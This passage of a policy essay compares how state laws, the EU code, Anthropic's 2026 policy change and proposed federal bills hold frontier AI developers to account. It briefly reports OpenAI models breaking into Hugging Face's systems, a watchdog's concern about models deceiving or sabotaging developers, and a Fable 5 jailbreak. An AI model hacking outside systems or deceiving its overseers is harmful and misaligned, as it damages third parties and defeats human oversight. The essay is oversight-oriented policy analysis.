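|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must explain | How it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and why it changed its framework | Much the same | Why each model's remaining risk is acceptable, and when that would stop being true |
| Main readers | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
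| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

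The EU code comes closest to an agency's duty to give reasons. A signatory has to justify going ahead with a particular model, describe how it made the decision and note whether outsiders had input. But the signatory gives this account to a regulator, and a competitor or a worried citizen cannot challenge a weak account in court.

California's law is more public and less demanding. A developer that publishes a thin justification for weakening its framework has probably still complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic complaint that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends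 the law as a source of evidence for later policy but agrees that California must become better able to evaluate companies. Qualified people are scarce. By the time the report appeared, one of its authors had joined the Office of Emergency Services and another had joined Anthropic.

### Self-regulation under an agency

Finance offers a model with more procedure. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, and almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

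FINRA files a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it, takes comments and approves or rejects it. When FINRA disciplines a member, federal law requires it to bring specific charges, hear the defence, keep a record and state the reasons for any penalty. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is a private regulator, but it owes all the main procedural duties because Congress wrote them into the statute that gives it power.

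An AI equivalent of FINRA could also ease the antitrust problem, since courts have often shielded conduct that the SEC actively supervises. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. A body with so few members would struggle to find staff or board members who were independent of those companies.

A private oversight body's power to stop a release would also be legally fragile. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the expulsion, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before any government review. A developer ordered by a private body to hold back its main product for three months would make the same argument. The body would need a federal agency able to review its orders within days, and no agency has that job now.

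### Voluntary procedure and its limits

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A framework sets out which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Some companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people and changed some passages. These exercises resemble a comment period, except that the companies had no duty to respond and could have ignored inconvenient results without explaining why.

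Meta's Oversight Board shows how much a voluntary duty to answer can achieve. Meta set up the Board to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it began taking cases in 2020. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days. In a review of its first five years, the Board reported that it had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them.

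That is a good record for advice nobody can enforce, though "progress" is a loose category and much of the evidence comes from Meta. The figure also leaves out decisions Meta never sent to the Board. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily, outside its usual procedure. Meta had followed its process on hundreds of smaller questions before bypassing it on the one most important to its politics.

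### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and most readers took this to mean that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

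Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It turned more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised new Risk Reports every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if the company clearly led the field, or if it trailed competitors that all had strong safety measures.

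Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the same day. Capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards planned for later models on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND finding that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

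Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported the remark.

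Under the *Fox* test, an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it, and address new facts and people's reliance on the old policy. Anthropic had no duty to give such an explanation, but its published account meets the test fairly well.

Anthropic acknowledged the change. In the policy, it describes the new approach as a departure from the old one and admits that it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. It is less direct in the announcement, where it never plainly states that it was dropping a promise to pause.

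The reasons are also adequate by a court's standard. The explanation of ambiguous thresholds is the strongest, because Anthropic said what it had expected in 2023, what it had found since and why the difference mattered. The competition argument is less well supported. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and did not estimate how long a pause would last or how quickly rivals would overtake it. But courts let agencies act on reasonable predictions.

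Anthropic's explanation is weaker on alternatives. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Trump administration should have considered options within the existing policy before ending protection for people who had come to the United States unlawfully as children. Anthropic's previous policy already gave it such an option, allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as it admitted the overall risk and pressed the government to act. The announcement does not mention this clause, and the new policy describes the old commitments as applying regardless of what others did.

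Williams and Freund suggest that using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They disliked the new version at first but came to prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still think Anthropic could have made more binding promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

An agency would probably have lost on reliance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from this impression and that breaking the promise will make later ones harder to believe. Anthropic's announcement does not discuss people who relied on the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does discuss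 them in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that it had been easy to think Anthropic was committing itself to pause, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". But he also wrote that these views were personal, and an agency cannot rely on a reason that only one of its officials has given.

Anthropic could fairly reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had already done so several times. The government made a similar point about its own disclaimers in the 2020 case. The Court answered that a disclaimer may weaken people's claim to have relied on a policy, but that the agency has to weigh that itself.

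There is little sign of pretext. Kaplan's explanation to *TIME* matches the argument in the policy, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. The new version of the policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over Claude, but no public evidence connects the two events. A court reviewing an agency's decision could check the dates of the drafts, but Anthropic has no duty to keep or disclose its drafts.

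A court would therefore probably have sent the decision back, and Anthropic could then have added a few pages on reliance and the old clause and still dropped the commitment. Critics such as Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had treated the people who believed in it. More procedure would at least have made the company address them.

SB 53's duty to justify material changes may not cover a company's most ambitious promises, because the company can keep them outside the document that the state enforces. Anthropic, for example, complies with the law through its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

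### Whether companies follow their own frameworks

In October 2024, Anthropic published one of the few detailed self-assessments, covering its first year under its safety policy. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some evaluations, and not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may have been sensible, but a company that reviews itself can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

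Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, narrowing the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor and logged it publicly. An agency that relaxed a safety rule for itself a week before the rule first applied would have had to explain the timing.

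Anthropic's new policy calls for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund write that for most purposes the company will still be "grading its own homework".

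*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the pledges they had made in 2023. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The study could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly.

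The first public allegation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the framework required at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company considered the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure this.

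In a similar dispute over an agency's reading of its own rule, *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) allows a judge to defer to the agency only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, considered and not a surprise to those affected. OpenAI published its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model, so the reading was not invented after the complaint. But OpenAI had not clarified the framework beforehand, and Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear. A judge who agreed with Calvin would not have considered deferring to OpenAI's interpretation.

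No judge has considered the complaint, and no public finding on it is known. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Critics of an agency could have sued, but under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the office can decide not to act without explaining why.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, several OpenAI models, including one not yet released, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI tools. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic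 scale.

State officials have turned to their general powers instead. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called a "complete lack of oversight". Florida has sued the company for deceptive practices, alleging that it released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Deception law can apply to false statements in a safety framework, but it gives companies no reason to make statements specific enough to be proven false.

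California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena lets the state demand internal documents that SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish, including any records the company made before running those models.

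## Procedure in the proposed federal laws

State investigators may find out how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face, but only Congress could give a federal official clear power to stop such a model before it did so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three bills that would grant that power. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

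Anthropic wrote a fourth text, a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company had been showing it to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October.

None of the four proposals is law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills, since Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision.

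### The four texts compared

The FRONTIER Act's detailed procedure in the table comes from the July version. Trahan's revision contains no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July bill, would leave stronger state laws in place. "General law" means that the APA or the Freedom of Information Act would govern that point unless the bill sets a different rule.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
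|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations that Commerce licenses | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators who register with Commerce |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A new regulator in Commerce | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Approval first or block later | Block | Approval before release | Tests before internal or outside use, then a possible block | Block |
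| Burden of proof | The secretary, at a hearing | The developer | General law | Commerce |
| Written reasons | A finding, plus the conditions for lifting the order | General law | General law | Commerce's petition and the judge's ruling |
| Public comment | On rules, but not on orders | General law | General law | Commerce could set no safety standards to comment on |
| Secrecy | Companies may redact trade secrets and security details; Congress receives every order | General law | General law | Court filings are public unless a judge seals them |
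| Deadlines | 72 hours to refer an imminent risk; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | General law | Most measures start after 18 months | 72 hours to report an imminent risk |
| Emergency power | Suspend or restrict release, development or internal use | Block dangerous models | Halting orders almost at once | Only through the court |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | General law | General law | The judge decides "without deference" |

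The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure is the most detailed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would need a written finding, and the secretary could renew the order only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

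The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to Commerce's June order against Anthropic, but it might not have prevented that order. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that reveals weaknesses in websites probably falls well below that threshold, and Commerce could say that it was controlling exports.

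### Who has to persuade whom

Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the developer must persuade the regulator that its model is safe enough. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must persuade a judge that the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first, but the secretary then bears the burden of proof.

The choice matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for dangerous-capability tests. Suppose a model fails one, and the failure implies a 10 percent chance that releasing it now will lead to an attack costing $10 billion. A two-week delay would cost the developer and its customers $200 million and give the developer time to fix the fault. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of $1 billion, five times the cost of waiting, and waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2 percent. But the government would lose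 if it had to show that an attack was more likely than not.

Anthropic's draft is less strict than that, because Commerce would have to prove only a foreseeable and imminent *risk* of disaster. But the draft doesn't specify how likely the disaster must be, so a judge could have to decide whether a 10 percent chance is enough. The July FRONTIER text has the same gap, since it defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending". Elsewhere, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) directs evaluators to weigh the probability and size of a model's benefits and risks when they judge a company's safeguards. Congress could apply the same test to emergency orders.

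The standard of review can matter as much as the burden. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own expertise. Anthropic's draft would instead have the judge decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators, and would require Commerce to make a detailed case of its own, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

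The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. That omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, because Commerce would already have had to show a danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. Still, a judge will naturally give weight to the harms the draft lists, and Congress could correct the imbalance by adding one sentence.

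The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude gives Anthropic reasons to want a judge who does not defer to officials. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's critics, thinks the company now worries more about what the government might do to Anthropic than about whether the government can control the whole industry. This helps explain the draft but is a weaker justification for it, because a rule against pretext would protect a company from a vindictive official without making every honest official prove the science from scratch.

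### A model that fails a test two weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 14 days, and an outside evaluator then finds that the model can break into a replica of a hospital's network without human help. The table shows how the case would proceed under a licensing law with ordinary APA procedure and under a law like Anthropic's draft.

| | Approval by an agency | Court order that the government seeks |
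|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The agency learns of the failed test while the developer's application is pending | The evaluator decides whether the result amounts to an imminent risk of the kind the law lists |
| By day 3 | The agency can ask for fixes or more tests | If it does, the evaluator must tell Commerce |
| Days 3 to 14 | The developer explains why its safeguards are good enough | Commerce writes its own case and files a petition, and the developer replies |
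| Day 14, if nobody has decided | The model stays off the market | The model goes on sale |
| Afterwards | The agency must briefly explain a refusal; the developer can sue over the refusal or an unreasonable delay | Commerce can still ask for an order, but people are already using the model |

The approval law protects hospitals even if the agency does nothing, but the agency does not have to explain its inaction. The APA requires it to finish licensing proceedings "within a reasonable time", which can mean many months, and a lawsuit over the delay would almost certainly continue past the planned launch date. An official who disliked the developer could therefore do it great harm by delaying approval, without giving a written reason.

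Under the court-order law, Commerce must explain itself in public filings or drop the matter. But it would have about 11 days to understand a test that somebody else ran and build an independent case. It might ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours and which normally lapses after 14 days unless extended. If the evaluator decided that the failed test did not show an *imminent* risk, Commerce might not hear about the failure.

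The July FRONTIER text would put the same case on a different schedule. If the evaluator referred the model on day 3 and the secretary issued a provisional order on day 4, that order would lapse on day 49, and a final order issued that day would lapse on day 139. The secretary could keep the model off the market for four and a half months. If the secretary let the deadlines pass, the developer could release the model.

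The consequences of a late decision also depend on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because it controlled the servers the model ran on. Nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good argument for requiring approval before a company publishes a dangerous model's weights, even if the law lets a hosted model go on sale by default.

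### When the agency is late

A law that sets a deadline can still fail if it rewards delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint that would require models to be evaluated before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as the evaluator had enough staff to keep up with every release.

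The July FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. It would give a new under secretary 180 days to finish three rulemakings with public comment, less than half the median time that Cato found for major rules. The bill does little more than define the office that would do this work, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If the under secretary missed the deadline, large developers would still have to publish safety frameworks after a year, but those frameworks would not have to meet any federal minimum.

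The July text also has a flaw that more staff would not fix. The under secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations but could not lower it. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with half as much computing power, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. It also affects the quality of the secretary's reasons, because until then the secretary could halt a model as unacceptably dangerous without any federal standard of what is acceptable. The secretary would therefore set policy through the first orders, one company at a time.

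The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", a power that none of the other proposals contains in this form. A developer would have a strong case for public comment on how officials measured that growth, because the measurement would determine which companies had to slow down.

Evaluators can also have an incentive to be lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the July FRONTIER text, developers would also hire their evaluators, but Commerce would first have to determine that an evaluator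 is independent of the industry, and would have to revoke its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Reviewers without clients can be lenient too, as those at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were.

### Amodei's plan and its critics

In November Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan gives the government a larger role than Anthropic's October draft does. How much larger depends on whether Commerce could block a training run itself or would have to ask a judge.

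David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. In October 2025, he had already accused Anthropic of pursuing a capture strategy and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies bend the rules to their advantage. Rich companies can afford paperwork that would bankrupt a small one, and a company that writes the first draft of a law influences every later draft. The worry is strongest for licensing, because a newcomer cannot earn anything until an official approves its product. But the July FRONTIER text puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and few startups would meet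 those thresholds. A waiting period would mostly preserve companies' current ranking, which would help the leader but also burden it.

Safety advocates make almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's draft would constrain the government too much. Calvin argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. A lawsuit like the one four nonprofits filed in San Francisco in November might then fail at the start. Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research are good but do not make up for the rest.

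Anthropic first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies", but its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

Other critics care more about who writes the safety standards than about who goes to court. In a letter to Senate leaders published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three demands if its evaluators count as independent, but Trahan's revised bill would not because it omits the standards. Some in industry objected even to the audits in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, according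 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), favours independent monitors inside the companies. The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. This would improve procedure, because a developer could challenge a statutory refusal more easily than an informal White House request.

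### Public reasons with a classified annex

Each of the four proposals would sometimes require officials to explain a danger they could not safely describe in full. They could split the explanation into a public statement and a classified annex. The statement would state the legal authority, the type of danger, who ran the tests, what the order forbids, when it lapses and what the developer must do to end it. The annex would contain the test questions, the intelligence and the method of attack.

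In June, Commerce could have published a few sentences describing the Fable 5 jailbreak in general terms, without the prompt itself, and stating that the restriction would last until Anthropic fixed the vulnerability. Attackers could not have used the description against Fable 5, because Anthropic had taken the model offline, although they might have tried the same technique on a rival's model.

The annex would still be useful to a developer with cleared staff. Anthropic has held a Top Secret facility clearance, so its engineers could have read the test results and pointed out mistakes. A small developer usually has nobody who can do this. In some national security cases, British courts appoint a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the party barred from seeing it, but generally cannot discuss it with them afterwards. A special advocate would be a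 poor substitute for an engineer who knows the model, but better than leaving the evidence unchallenged.

Officials would be tempted to put everything in the annex, as the White House has kept its whole voluntary framework secret. Congress could guard against this by letting a judge read the annex and the public statement and move passages between them. It could also provide that an order has no effect without a public statement.

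### A short hold and a prompt hearing

Existing laws combine a brief automatic delay with a burden on the government. Since the 1970s, companies planning large mergers have had to notify federal officials and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can lengthen the wait by asking for more documents, but they need a judge's order to block the deal. The FDA can detain suspect food for up to 30 days. If the owner appeals, the agency must offer a hearing and rule within five days, and the detention ends if the agency misses that deadline.

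A similar rule for frontier models might work as follows:

1. Within a day of a failed test, Commerce could order a 14-day hold, with a public statement and, if necessary, an annex.
2. The developer would reply by day 5.
3. A judge, or an official who had no part in the order, would hold a hearing by day 10, at which Commerce would have to justify the hold.
4. The hold would lapse on day 14 unless the judge or official had extended it in writing.

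In the hospital example, a hold that Commerce could not justify would do the developer almost no harm, because the planned release was two weeks away. A hold on a model already on sale would do much more harm, so Commerce should need stronger evidence for one. The hearing should also be separate from the original decision, because officials tend to defend decisions they have publicly committed to.

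Companies could respond by testing later or defining failure narrowly, so the hold would work only if the law specified when the test takes place and what counts as failing. Commerce might also order one hold after another, which Congress could prevent by requiring new evidence each time. Staffing is the harder constraint, because a hearing by day 10 is of little use unless someone outside the company can rerun the failed test by then. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR designs, most of the people able to do that would work for the evaluators whose finding was in dispute.
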